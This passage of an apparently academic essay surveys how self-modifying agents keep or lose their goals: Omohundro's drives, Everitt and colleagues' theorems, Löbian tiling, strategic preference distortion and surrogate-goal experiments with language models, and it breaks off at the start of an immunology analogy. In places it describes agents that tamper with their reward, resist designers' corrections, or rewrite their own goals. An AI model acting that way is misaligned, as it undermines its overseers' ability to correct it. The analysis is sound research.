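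An agent that chooses its own changes might be better at keeping its goals. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions, which score outcomes. He called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless counteracted. An agent judges a proposed change by its expected results, and if it changes its goal, its future self will stop working towards the current goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) restates the argument with the example of a chess robot that resists an attempt to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro allowed for rare exceptions in which an agent gains by changing its goals.

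Suppose someone offers the hospital's agent a modification that would block more malware but make it indifferent to nurses' access. If Omohundro is right, the agent counts the future loss of access against the modification and refuses it. Premise 4 is then false of this agent, even if it can rewrite any of its parts. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a theoretical design for a self-improving program, is similar. It can rewrite any of its code, including its utility function, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its current utility function. So an agent may be able to change its goal and still be unlikely to do so.

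Hibbard turned part of this reasoning into a theorem. At each step, his agent chooses an action and the policy that will make its next choice. It picks the pair with the highest expected utility, discounting later utility at a constant rate. Hibbard proved that the agent never switches policy, provided that nothing in the environment can read or alter its program and that it switches only for a strict improvement. His proof is by contradiction. If another policy had strictly higher expected utility, then after some observation its next choice would have higher expected utility than the original policy's. This is impossible because the original policy, by definition, always makes the choice with the highest expected utility.

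Hibbard's agent can still learn about new threats. It revises its model of the world from past events as part of how it works, without having to choose to. Only changes to its utility function and its discounting have to pass the forward-looking test, and they fail. Hibbard restated the result in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) for agents that have unlimited resources and stand apart from their environment, neither of which is true of any real agent.

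### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt, Filan and colleagues found that Omohundro's conclusion depends on how an agent calculates the value of its actions. In their model, an action at time *t* consists of doing something in the world and selecting the agent's next utility function uₜ₊₁ or next policy πₜ₊₁. Utility at each step is between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less, so an agent's total discounted utility is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

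Let *h* be the history after the action, E the average over what the agent thinks may happen, and V(*h*, π) the value of what follows if policy π makes the later choices. The value Q of an action is then one of the following:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have by then, so Q = E[uₜ₊₁(*h*) + γV(*h*, π)].
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its current utility function, but assumes that its current policy π will go on making its choices, so Q = E[uₜ(*h*) + γV(*h*, π)].
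- A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but recognises that the policy it adopts now will make its later choices, so Q = E[uₜ(*h*) + γV(*h*, πₜ₊₁)].

By Theorem 14, a hedonistic agent can do no better than to make itself satisfied with everything. Let u′ be a utility function that gives every history the top score, so that u′(*h*) = 1, and let π′ be a policy that adopts u′ at every step. Then V(*h*, π) ≤ V(*h*, π′) for every policy π and every history *h*.

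For ignorant agents, Theorem 15 compares two policies, π and π*, that differ only in the self-modifications they make after a history *h*. If no policy's choices depend on past modifications, V(*h*, π*) = V(*h*, π). The agent is indifferent between the two because it does not expect a modification to affect what it does. It may therefore accidentally damage itself or its goal.

Theorem 16 is the reassuring one. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy π₁, then at every later time *t*

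Q(*h*, πₜ(*h*)) = Q(*h*, π₁(*h*))

where Q uses the original utility function u₁. Whatever policy the agent has switched to, its next action is worth exactly as much, by the original standard, as the action its first policy would have chosen. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but only in ways that cost the goal nothing.

The proof goes step by step. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a policy that would do worse than π₁ after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, this policy has a strictly lower expected value than π₁, so the agent will not choose it. Unlike Hibbard, Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way. They also point out that Hibbard's guarantee is weak, because it holds for ignorant agents and shows only that one of the best policies leaves the agent unmodified.

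Their main example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on making legal moves and winning, and its utility function is that reward. It then discovers a bug that lets it type a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose, for example, that γ is 0.9 and good play earns an average of 0.6 per step, for a total value of 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. An agent that no longer cared about winning would earn 0.1 per step. If the agent can make one last good move while it gives the command, its future is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.5 by the original standard.

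| Agent | Expected value of keeping its utility function | Expected value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps it |

The realistic agent leaves its utility function alone, but it might still tamper with the chess program so that it received the full reward even for lost games. Tampering would serve the agent's goal, which is the reward, and Everitt and colleagues say their theorem does not rule it out. A realistic agent in the hospital would likewise protect whatever score its designers had given it, even if the score was a poor measure of patient care.

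### What the theorems leave out

Theorem 16 applies only to an agent that foresees the effects of modifying itself, judges them by its current utility function, and always picks the best option. The ignorant agent doesn't foresee these effects, and the hedonistic agent doesn't judge them by its current utility function. Many AI systems learn from rewards, and Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent built to maximise its utility at each moment has an incentive to change its utility function.

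The model covers only changes that the agent makes to itself, but malware could overwrite the hospital agent's files regardless of its utility function. Hibbard concedes that an agent may be unable to stop others from corrupting its implementation. The model also assumes that the agent's modifications do not directly affect how the environment behaves. That assumption fails if an attacker chooses targets based on their goals and can tell when those goals have changed.

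Stable goals can also hinder adaptation. An agent has to explore by trying actions that look inferior to learn more about them. Exploration usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. It may also resist its designers' corrections. In such cases the goal survives, but the agent may handle the next new attack less well.

Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that abandoning a goal does not make an agent fail to take the means to its ends, because the abandoned goal is no longer one of them. The agent therefore never acts irrationally in abandoning it. This matters less for predicting what a realistic agent will do, since it makes the choice while it still has the old goal and calculates that the change would serve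 that goal badly. But if Southan, Ward and Semler are right, the agent's design protects its goals, and intelligence or rationality alone would not.

### Trusting a more capable successor

An agent will find it hardest to foresee the effects of a change that makes it more intelligent. If it could already work out everything its improved self would do, it would have little need of the improvement. Instead, it needs general reasons to trust that self. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for research on the problem, describes this self-trust as the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification.

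In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, with similar goals, which approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The most straightforward version relies on formal proof, which seems the strongest basis for trust, but it runs into a difficulty they call the *Löbian obstacle*.

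Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't examine every action the successor will take, so it needs to prove that any action T proves safe is safe. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb prevents this. If T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, then T can already prove S. If T could prove this conditional for every statement, it could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The agent can avoid this problem by building a successor that relies on a weaker system than T, but that successor will need a still weaker system for its own successor.

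The obstacle does not imply that goals must change. An agent that can't prove a successor safe may decline to build it, which keeps the goal secure but forgoes the improvement. Or it may go ahead on weaker evidence and accept some risk. The obstacle does show that the perfect foresight in Theorem 16 may be unavailable even to an agent that reasons flawlessly.

Researchers have since found several ways around the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided it in simple settings, but left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide on changes to itself. In their 2018 review, Everitt, Lea and Hutter credit a theory of mathematical uncertainty, developed by Garrabrant and colleagues, with avoiding such obstacles. *Working through a small tiling result* describes a program that proves that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly, though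 its author expects the method to be brittle. In the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, one researcher reports losing interest in the Löbian approach because results based on probability seem strong enough.

One of these results, by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, is that an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it has coherent beliefs and knows all their logical consequences. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines an agent that makes errors in predicting its own best future choice. Such an error can create a preference for self-modification no larger than the error itself. But some reason to self-modify may remain unless the error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns.

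### Whether small errors accumulate

A tiny preference for a bad modification can still do great damage later. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relaxed the assumption that a realistic agent always makes the best choice. Their agent may choose any option whose expected value is within ε of the best. They proved that by step *t* the agent's expected loss from then on, measured by its original goal, can be as large as

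min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

to within a factor of γ. The formula follows from discounting. When the agent makes its first choice, a loss of δ at step *t* counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ. The agent may accept any plan that costs up to ε by this reckoning, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹.

With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the bound is 0.01 at step 1 and about 1 at step 45, and it reaches the maximum of 10 at step 67. An agent that was just as imperfect at every step but could not modify itself would never lose more than 0.01. Heavier discounting speeds up the decline because the agent cares even less about the distant losses it is causing.

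Other imperfections do not grow in this way. If the agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by up to ε = 0.01, its loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2, however long it runs. If its probabilities for the next observation are off by 0.01, the loss is at most about 1.65. The loss stays bounded because the agent, though mistaken, never makes a change that looks bad to it. A new kind of attack could make its beliefs wrong by far more than 0.01, and it might then perform terribly, but it would still have no reason to rewrite its goal.

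This is good formal support for premise 5, but it describes the worst case. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. They do not claim that every such agent will perform this badly. They also measure lost value, which might reflect a loss of skill rather than a changed goal.

The accumulation of changes does not by itself make erosion certain either. Suppose each change that the hospital keeps has a 1% chance of damaging the agent's goal, and nothing ever repairs the damage. After 300 changes, there is about a 5% chance that the goal is intact, so erosion is very likely but not certain. If the risk instead halves with each change because the hospital gets better at checking, the total risk over an endless series of changes is at most 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%. An argument that the goal will almost certainly erode would have to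 show that the risk per change does not fall quickly enough to prevent it.

### Agents without a separate goal

All these theorems describe an agent that has a utility function separate from its beliefs and skills and consults it before changing itself. A trained neural network may have no such function. Its goal, if it has one, may depend on the same parameters as its knowledge of pumps and logins. The training program also doesn't check each update against the network's current goal before applying it. Premise 4 is then close to true, because an update serves the goal only to the extent that the training signal reflects it.

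Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, have long disputed why advanced agents would have fixed goals. Sceptics point out that humans are very capable even though their goals change during their lives, and that people often welcome these changes. Omohundro's argument explains why an agent that already had one overriding goal would keep it, but not why training would produce such an agent rather than one with general planning skills that it applies to many different goals.

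The usual answer is that unstable goals tend to become stable. An agent whose goals keep changing is like a group of agents fighting over the same resources. In one participant's example, a woman turns into a werewolf at every full moon. While she is human, she has reason to chain up the werewolf or find a cure, or the two might compromise. Any of these would make her goals more stable. However, nothing guarantees that the surviving goal is the one a designer wanted, and the process may start only once the agent is capable enough to notice and manage its own conflicts.

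Other participants think that learning systems have many values, each active in certain situations. In an unfamiliar situation, a system's existing values may be poor guides, and it may then adopt a new value that conflicts with them as little as possible. They compare this to a person with ordinary moral views who adopts a moral theory to choose between charities, then limits the theory where it conflicts with those views. If this is right, adapting to new threats changes what an agent pursues, but mostly by adding new values. Whether the original goal erodes depends on how much the new values reduce its influence.

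### Which premises survive

The premises fare differently for different kinds of agent.

| Agent | Can its goal change? (premises 1–3) | What decides which changes last? (premise 4) | Does damage to the goal accumulate? (premise 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal realistic agent | Yes, if it can rewrite itself | Its current goal | No |
| Self-play program with a fixed scoring rule | The scoring rule cannot | Results under that rule | Not to the rule |
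| Realistic agent that makes small errors of choice | Yes | Mostly its current goal | It can, in the worst case |
| Trained agent with a learned goal | Yes | The training signal | It can, if the signal omits the goal |

The ideal realistic agent is a counterexample to the claim that adapting always changes an agent's goals. It can learn about attacks that its designers never imagined, and it has no reason to give up its goal. However, no real agent has its foresight. Self-play is a counterexample that people have built, but only for goals that a written rule can score.

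The argument is most convincing for an agent like the hospital's, if it learned its goal in training and continues to train against new attacks. Even here, the argument doesn't need premise 2. The agent's goal can change because its designers had no way to separate the goal from the rest of the network, not because separating it would have made some threat unanswerable. Whether premises 4 and 5 hold then depends on what the training signal covers and how well the hospital checks each new version, both of which can vary between hospitals.

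## Changing goals deliberately to deter or deflect threats

An agent that understands the consequences of changing its goal will normally refuse to change it, because its future self would stop working towards what it wants now. But an agent may sometimes serve its present goal best by visibly adopting a different one, because attackers who can tell what an agent wants will choose their targets and demands accordingly.

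Suppose extortionists threaten to destroy the hospital's records unless it pays a ransom. The hospital would lose 100 points if the records were destroyed and 20 if it paid, so the agent pays, and extortionists who know this keep coming back. If the agent visibly hated paying, enough to subtract another 200 points for it, it would refuse, and most extortionists would have no reason to threaten it. However, the hospital would lose 100 points instead of 20 each time one attacked anyway. By the hospital's original standard, the hatred is worth having only if it deters more than four threats in five.

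### Why a small distortion can pay

The idea that a player can gain by wanting something other than its own payoff goes back at least to the economist Thomas Schelling in 1960. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved in *What to maximize if you must* that this is almost always true in one broad class of games.

In these games, each player chooses from a continuous range of actions, such as how much to produce. Player 1's true payoff is Π(x₁, x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the two players' actions. But the player acts to maximise

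Π(x₁, x₂) + B(x₁, x₂, *t*)

where B is a distortion and *t* is its degree. When *t* is 0, B is 0 and the player wants only its true payoff. B might be *t* times the opponent's payoff, for example, so that a positive *t* means altruism and a negative *t* means spite. The players see each other's degrees of distortion and then reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions in which neither player can do better, by its own distorted standard, by changing its action alone.

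The theorem covers almost every combination of payoffs and types of distortion, roughly meaning that a combination picked at random would satisfy it with probability 1. If the opponent is undistorted, some non-zero *t* gives player 1 a higher true payoff than *t* = 0. This *t* may be positive or negative, and slight spite usually lowers player 1's true payoff in games where slight altruism raises it.

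To see why, let *f*(*t*) be player 1's true payoff in equilibrium. Its rate of change at *t* = 0 is

*f*′(0) = (∂Π/∂x₁)(dx₁/d*t*) + (∂Π/∂x₂)(dx₂/d*t*)

The first term is the direct effect of player 1's own change of action, which is zero because an undistorted player is already at the top of its payoff curve, where the slope is zero. The second term is the effect of the opponent's reaction. The opponent does not choose its action to maximise player 1's payoff, so this term is zero only by coincidence. A slight distortion therefore has almost no direct effect on player 1's payoff, but it changes the opponent's behaviour enough to affect that payoff.

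### Two firms in one market

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost. If they produce q₁ and q₂, the price is 1 − q₁ − q₂. When both want only profit, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9, or about 0.111.

Now suppose firm 1 also values its own output, with weight *t*, so that it maximises q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂) + *t*q₁. Each firm's best reply to the other is

q₁ = (1 + *t* − q₂)/2 and q₂ = (1 − q₁)/2

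Solving these gives q₁ = (1 + 2*t*)/3 and q₂ = (1 − *t*)/3, with a price of (1 − *t*)/3. Firm 1's true profit, which leaves out the value it puts on output, is

(1 + 2*t*)(1 − *t*)/9

If *t* is 0.01, firm 1 raises its output from 0.333 to 0.34. This would lower its profit by about 0.00004 if firm 2 did not react. But firm 2 cuts its output to 0.33, which adds about 0.00113 to firm 1's profit. The direct loss grows with the square of *t* and eventually equals the gain from firm 2's cut. Firm 1's profit peaks at 1/8 when *t* is 1/4, where firm 2's profit falls to 1/16.

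Firm 2 can do the same. If the weights are *t*₁ and *t*₂, firm 1 earns (1 + 2*t*₁ − *t*₂)(1 − *t*₁ − *t*₂)/9, and it earns the most by setting *t*₁ = (1 − *t*₂)/4. Both firms settle on a weight of 1/5. Each then produces 0.4 and earns 0.08, less than it earned at the start.

| Profits of firm 1 and firm 2 | Firm 2 values only profit | Firm 2 has a weight of 1/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 values only profit | 0.111, 0.111 | 0.071, 0.124 |
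| Firm 1 has a weight of 1/5 | 0.124, 0.071 | 0.080, 0.080 |

Neither firm can improve its position by going back to profit alone, since its earnings would fall from 0.080 to 0.071.

Mutual distortion of visible goals can hurt rivals, but it can also leave both players better off when they are partners. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007), by the same three economists, analyses a family of games that has this market as a limiting case. In some of these games, one player's effort helps the other and encourages it to work harder. Applied to a moderate benefit of this kind, their formulas show both players settling at a weight of about 0.09, with each one's payoff rising from 0.444 to 0.463.

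### What opponents have to see

Firm 1 gains only because firm 2 knows about its weight on output. If the weight were secret, firm 1 would simply produce too much. Heifetz and colleagues calculated what happens when players see each other's preferences in only some encounters. Applied to the two firms, their formula gives a final weight of

*t* = 2(1 − ρ)/(10 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of encounters in which preferences are hidden. The weight is 0.2 if the firms always see each other's preferences, 0.105 if they see them half the time, 0.022 if they see them one time in ten, and 0 if they never do. The same formula applies if preferences are always visible but a share ρ of encounters involve no opponent at all. An agent that spends most of its time on disk failures therefore has less to gain from a distorted goal than one that spends it on extortionists.

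Distortions can survive even when opponents see them imperfectly. Heifetz and colleagues showed this in one example with the same kind of payoffs, where each player sees the other's *t* with a random error of limited size. They could not extend the result to games in general, because games with hidden information tend to have many equilibria, and it is unclear which one a small distortion would lead to.

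An agent might also try to fake a distortion. If faking cost nothing, opponents would ignore the display and the advantage would disappear. Heifetz and colleagues assumed that faking costs *c* times the square of the gap between the displayed and the true *t*. With *c* at 1, the two firms would end up with a true weight of 0.163 and a displayed weight of 0.204, so they would be exaggerating real distortions.

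The theorem's argument from small distortions also fails when an agent has only a few options, because a slight change in what it wants may not change what it does. The hospital agent, for example, chooses only between isolating a ward and leaving it connected, though some large distortion might still help.

An agent can also get the benefit without changing its goal. At *t* = 1/4, firm 1 produces 1/2. If it still wanted only profit but signed a binding contract to produce 1/2, firm 2 would cut back just as much and firm 1 would earn the same 1/8. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton argue that earlier models of evolving preferences left out such commitments. When they added players that stick to a fixed action, altruism and spite were no longer the only stable outcomes.

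They then added a payoff penalty for complicated strategies. In a single game, a fixed action was the only stable strategy. But when simulated players faced many different games and lost enough payoff for each rule specific to one game, the population returned to altruistic or spiteful preferences. This may matter for open-ended adaptation, because a hatred of paying extortionists also covers kinds of extortion that nobody has foreseen and so nobody could write into a contract in advance. The agent could wait and commit when the new threat appears, but the attacker may already have committed by then.

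### Selection and choice

The owners of firm 1 could work through these calculations and hire a manager known to care about output. Heifetz and colleagues point out that their theorem also covers such delegation, so in almost every such game a player gains by delegating to somebody with different preferences. The owners' goal stays the same. Likewise, a hospital that makes its agent hate paying ransoms still judges the results by patient care.

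Selection can produce the same distortions without anyone choosing them. The theorem's second part concerns large populations that contain every degree of distortion. Members meet at random, and those with higher true payoffs become more common because they have more descendants or because others copy them. Such a population never settles on members who want only the true payoff, and in the market example it would converge on a weight of 1/5. This result describes which goals spread through a population. It isn't evidence that an individual's goal changes, since every member may keep the same goal for life.

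Selection of this kind also needs an initial variety of goals and many encounters. A hospital with one agent and one attacker has neither, but its nightly testing program comes closer to having both. If the program tested new versions against live opponents that could inspect them, it might install a version averse to paying, even though no version had chosen that aversion and nobody at the hospital had asked for it.

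### An AI that rewrites its own goal

An AI system that could rewrite its own utility function could make the owners' choice for itself. It would have reason to do so if it expected the change to make it do better by its current utility function. Usually, this will be true only if other agents' treatment of the system affects how well it does, and if those agents can see at least part of the change.

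In one of Omohundro's exceptions to goal protection, an AI adds a desire for revenge, even when revenge would set back its other goals, and reveals this desire to an opponent, which could deter an attack. An AI could also give itself a strong aversion to breaking promises, so that others would trust it, or to paying blackmailers. Planning to refuse blackmail without changing its goals would be less effective, because paying would best serve those goals once the threat had arrived, and a blackmailer who could read the AI's utility function would know that. An attacker who could read it could even threaten to destroy everything the AI valued unless it changed its goals. Changing them might then be the best option by the original goals.

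Such a change is hard to design well. A supplier that refuses to renew a software licence without a higher fee is also threatening to withhold something, so an AI that hated giving in to any pressure could not buy what it needed. The AI would also have to convince others that it had no hidden mechanism for restoring the old goal later.

How much an AI's goals change depends on how intense the competition is. An AI much more powerful than everyone around it doesn't need to influence them and can keep its goal. At the other extreme, many AIs with the same technology might compete for resources they need to survive, with no agreement to limit the contest. If falling slightly behind were fatal, any AI that could gain an edge by giving more weight to impressing allies and deterring enemies would have to do so, and little of its original goal might remain.

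In the market example, the firms stop at 1/5 because a larger weight would cost more profit than the rival's retreat is worth. Contests between AIs may have a similar stopping point. The extreme outcome requires that each further sacrifice of the original goal brings an advantage that no AI can do without. Nobody knows whether real competition between AIs would meet that condition.

### Surrogate goals

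Attackers who carry out their threats can still harm the hospital, even if it hates paying. A *surrogate goal* is a new goal that an agent adopts so that threats will target that goal instead of what the agent originally cared about.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice, who fears death threats, makes herself care strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across ever exists. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. Alice may still hand over her money, but if she refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the result is a harmless sphere.

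Suppose the hospital's agent refuses three ransom demands in ten, and extortionists always carry out a threat after a refusal. The hospital's average loss per threat is

0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 44

If the extortionists threatened a surrogate goal instead, and the agent paid just as often, the average loss would be 0.7 × 20 = 14. The extortionists would collect as much as before, so they would have no reason to object.

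This is an example of a *safe Pareto improvement*. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, uses the term for a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Formally, a rule *f* replaces the agents' strategies *p* with new strategies *f*(*p*), and each agent must do at least as well under *f*(*p*) as under *p* for every *p* in a specified set. Another example is an agreement to bargain as usual but to accept the result of a simulated war, instead of fighting a real one, if the talks fail. Neither arrangement requires the parties to agree on what is fair.

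A surrogate goal has to meet several conditions. It should rarely matter outside threats, or the agent will waste effort on it. It should also be separate enough from the original goal that one act cannot harm both. Preventing murder would be a poor surrogate for Alice, since killing her would violate both goals. Threatening the surrogate should be about as attractive to an extortionist as threatening the original. If it is much more attractive, there will be more threats, and if it is less attractive, extortionists will ignore it. Baumann also suggests a dormant version that becomes active only when somebody makes a threat. This would interfere less with the agent's other work, but the agent would need a reliable way to tell threats from offers to trade.

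### Experiments with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing other people from burning their own money. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in the company's directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. A third version contains a pointless threat, which the model should ignore.

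They compared four methods:

- A *prompt* explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt this one.
- *Fine-tuning*, or further training on examples, taught the model to respond to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones.
- A *three-step* method asked the model in separate conversations to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary one, and respond to the translation.
- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned for the translation.

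The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat and compared how often a model gave in to surrogate threats after the change with how often it had given in to ordinary threats before. Fine-tuning matched the old behaviour best, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The fine-tuning results come from 32 scenarios that the model had not seen in training. In the three-step method, GPT-3.5 often refused to do the translation, which left usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

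Another 1,216 scenarios tested for side effects. In these, money might burn for reasons other than a threat, such as a bush fire. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the model wrote out its reasoning and by more than 10 when it did not. Fine-tuned models' choices changed by about 9 points, so these models had learned to react to burning money even when it was not a threat. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on tests of general ability, apparently because it refused more questions, but GPT-4 showed no such decline.

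The three-step method leaves the deciding model's parameters unchanged and shows it only an ordinary threat, yet the whole system behaves as though it cared about burning money. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls a policy *concession-equivalent* if it gives in to surrogate threats as readily as to threats against the original goal that are equally credible and cost the threatener about the same to carry out. An agent can follow such a policy without acquiring a new goal.

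The experiments included no extortionist, so they did not test whether attackers would switch to the surrogate. The prompts also partly shaped the models' ordinary behaviour. In early trials some models never gave in, which would have made the task trivial, so the researchers rewrote the prompts to produce more varied responses. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and newer models may find the task easier.

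### Credibility and bargaining power

Surrogate goals work only if attackers believe the agent has them. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that attackers usually judge what an agent values by what it spends effort on. Alice takes care to stay alive every day, but if her surrogate goal is well designed, she hardly ever does anything about platinum spheres. She could spend money on preventing them to prove that she cares, but that money would no longer serve her original goals. Baumann hopes that designers can avoid this conflict by making an AI's goals open to inspection. However, opening the hospital's agent to inspection might also show attackers how it detects them.

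If attackers do not believe in the surrogate goal, they will keep threatening the original one. Baumann replies that the agent is then no worse off than it would be without the surrogate goal, because it still has its original goal and still responds to threats against it. That is true if the change has no side effects, but the fine-tuned models show that it can have some.

A surrogate goal may also weaken an agent's bargaining position. An extortionist knows better than the agent how hard each threat would be to carry out. To be confident that the extortionist will prefer the surrogate, the agent has to make it a noticeably better target, which makes extortion more profitable. Baumann acknowledges this trade-off. If the agent had complete information, a tiny concession would be enough.

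People may also bargain differently when conflict does less damage. If refusing a ransom no longer endangers patient records, the hospital has a reason to install a tougher agent. Extortionists would then collect less from surrogate threats and, if they expected this, might return to real ones. They might also demand more, because failed negotiations would do less harm.

The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that an agent should take part only if the other side's demands do not depend on whether it does. Some researchers want a stricter condition, that the demands also be the same as if the other side had known in advance that the agent would refuse. For instance, the other side might demand 60% of a disputed resource whether or not the agent takes part, but would have demanded only 50% had it known in advance that the agent would refuse. This would meet the weaker condition but not the stricter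 one. Which condition is needed remains an open question.

There are proofs that agents would individually choose some safe Pareto improvements, assuming that they commit at the same time, that each can verify what the others would have done in different circumstances, and that none expects agents who refuse the improvement to bargain harder in response. Two AI systems that could read each other's code might meet these conditions. A hospital could hardly verify what an anonymous criminal gang would have done, so surrogate goals look more promising for dealings between AI systems than for defending a hospital's network.

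### When a recommended change becomes erosion

Adopting a weight of 1/4 on output does not erode Firm 1's original goal of profit, because the change raises its profit from 0.111 to 0.125, even though the firm then produces more than it would if it were maximizing profit alone. When both firms have weights of 1/5, each earns less than it did at first, but more than it would if it alone gave up its weight. The loss comes from their rivalry, and keeping the weight still serves each firm's original goal.

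The judgement is harder if the reason for the change disappears. Suppose firm 2 closes down. A firm that cared only about profit would now produce 0.5 and earn 0.25. Firm 1, with its weight of 1/4 on output, produces 0.625 and earns 0.234. It would make more profit by returning to its old goal, but it judges that option by its new goal. It values staying as it is at 0.234 + 0.25 × 0.625 = 0.391 and going back at 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.375, so it keeps the distortion.

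If firm 1 had foreseen that its rival might close and had judged the risk worth taking, its original goal justified the change, even counting this later loss. If it had not foreseen the closure, the distortion has lasted longer than the original goal justified, and it is reasonable to call its persistence erosion. An agent that faces threats nobody could list in advance will often fail to foresee such developments.

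Firm 1 could have arranged for the weight to lapse if firm 2 left the market, but not whenever dropping it would be profitable. While firm 2 produces 1/4, firm 1 could earn 0.141 by dropping the weight and producing 3/8. Firm 2 limits its output only because it knows that firm 1 will not do this, so firm 1 must sometimes keep the distortion even when its original goal would favour dropping it.

A series of changes can do more damage. Suppose the hospital's agent cares only about access to records, and it allies with an insurer's agent that cares only about privacy. To earn each other's trust, both adopt a goal that weighs access and privacy equally, and each expects this to serve its old goal better. A stronger agent then offers them a gain of 100 points in privacy if they give up 60 points of access and stop caring about access. They accept, because the trade is a net gain under their new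 goal. The hospital's agent has followed its current goal at every step, yet it no longer cares about the only thing it originally wanted. Only the second change was erosion, because the agent would have rejected it under its original goal.

The agent could guard against this by refusing any later change that its original goal would reject. But the insurer's agent might then trust it less, since its concern for privacy would depend on a goal that gives privacy no value. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a similar objection to surrogate goals, that an agent with one would have reason to remove it or to protect it with another surrogate. Baumann replies that the agent could also value keeping its modified goals, or could use a decision theory that picks the best policy in advance, so that it doesn't need to modify its goals. Valuing the modified goals for their own sake would make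 them more stable but would also make a mistaken modification harder to undo.

The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval might prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human is available. It suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach anyone. In the hospital, an attacker could exploit that exception by cutting the agent off from the staff.

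## How adaptive immunity attacks new pathogens and spares the body

Like the hospital's agent, the immune system has to meet unforeseen attacks without harming what it protects. Immunologists use the term *tolerance* to mean that it does not attack the body's own tissue. Nobody wrote this constraint down, and no part of the immune system understands it, so we can learn little from it about agents that reason about their goals. But the immune system is the best-studied natural example of open-ended adaptation under a constraint, and researchers have measured how well the constraint holds and what disadvantages it has.

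### Receptors made at random

The *innate* immune system responds to an infection at once, using a limited set of inherited receptors. The *adaptive* immune system takes a few days, but it can recognise almost any molecule and responds faster when it meets the same one again. Its main cells are B cells, which make antibodies (proteins that stick to microbes and toxins), and T cells, which kill infected cells or help other immune cells. Each B or T cell carries its own type of receptor. Anything these receptors recognise is called an *antigen*.

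The genome is far too small to hold a separate gene for every receptor. Instead, each developing cell assembles its receptor from a few gene segments picked at random. The Nobel Prize's *Immune tolerance* (2025), the scientific background to that year's prize in medicine, lists how many segments are available for the human T cell receptor, which has two chains. One chain combines one of 54 segments with one of 61, and the other combines one of about 67, one of 2 and one of 14. That allows (54 × 61) × (67 × 2 × 14), or about 6.2 million combinations. The cell also trims and adds DNA letters at random where the segments join, which raises the theoretical number of receptors above 10¹⁵. A person has only a small sample of these. Sodi, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity, Equality, and Inclusion in the naïve T Cell Receptor Repertoire*, estimate that an adult has at least 100 million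 different receptors on T cells that have not yet met their antigen.

This process uses no information about which microbes exist. When a new virus arrives, a few cells probably already have receptors that fit it. Those cells multiply, and some of their descendants remain for years as memory cells, so the encounter lastingly changes how the body responds. Frank Macfarlane Burnet proposed this account, the clonal selection theory, in 1957 (a clone is a cell together with its identical descendants).

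The process uses no information about the body either, so some of the random receptors bind the body's own molecules, or *self-antigens*. Paul Ehrlich named this danger "horror autotoxicus" in the early twentieth century. Burnet's answer was that the body removes self-reactive cells early in their development, according to *Quantitative Immunology for Physicists* (Altan-Bonnet, Mora and Walczak, 2019).

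### Deletion in the thymus

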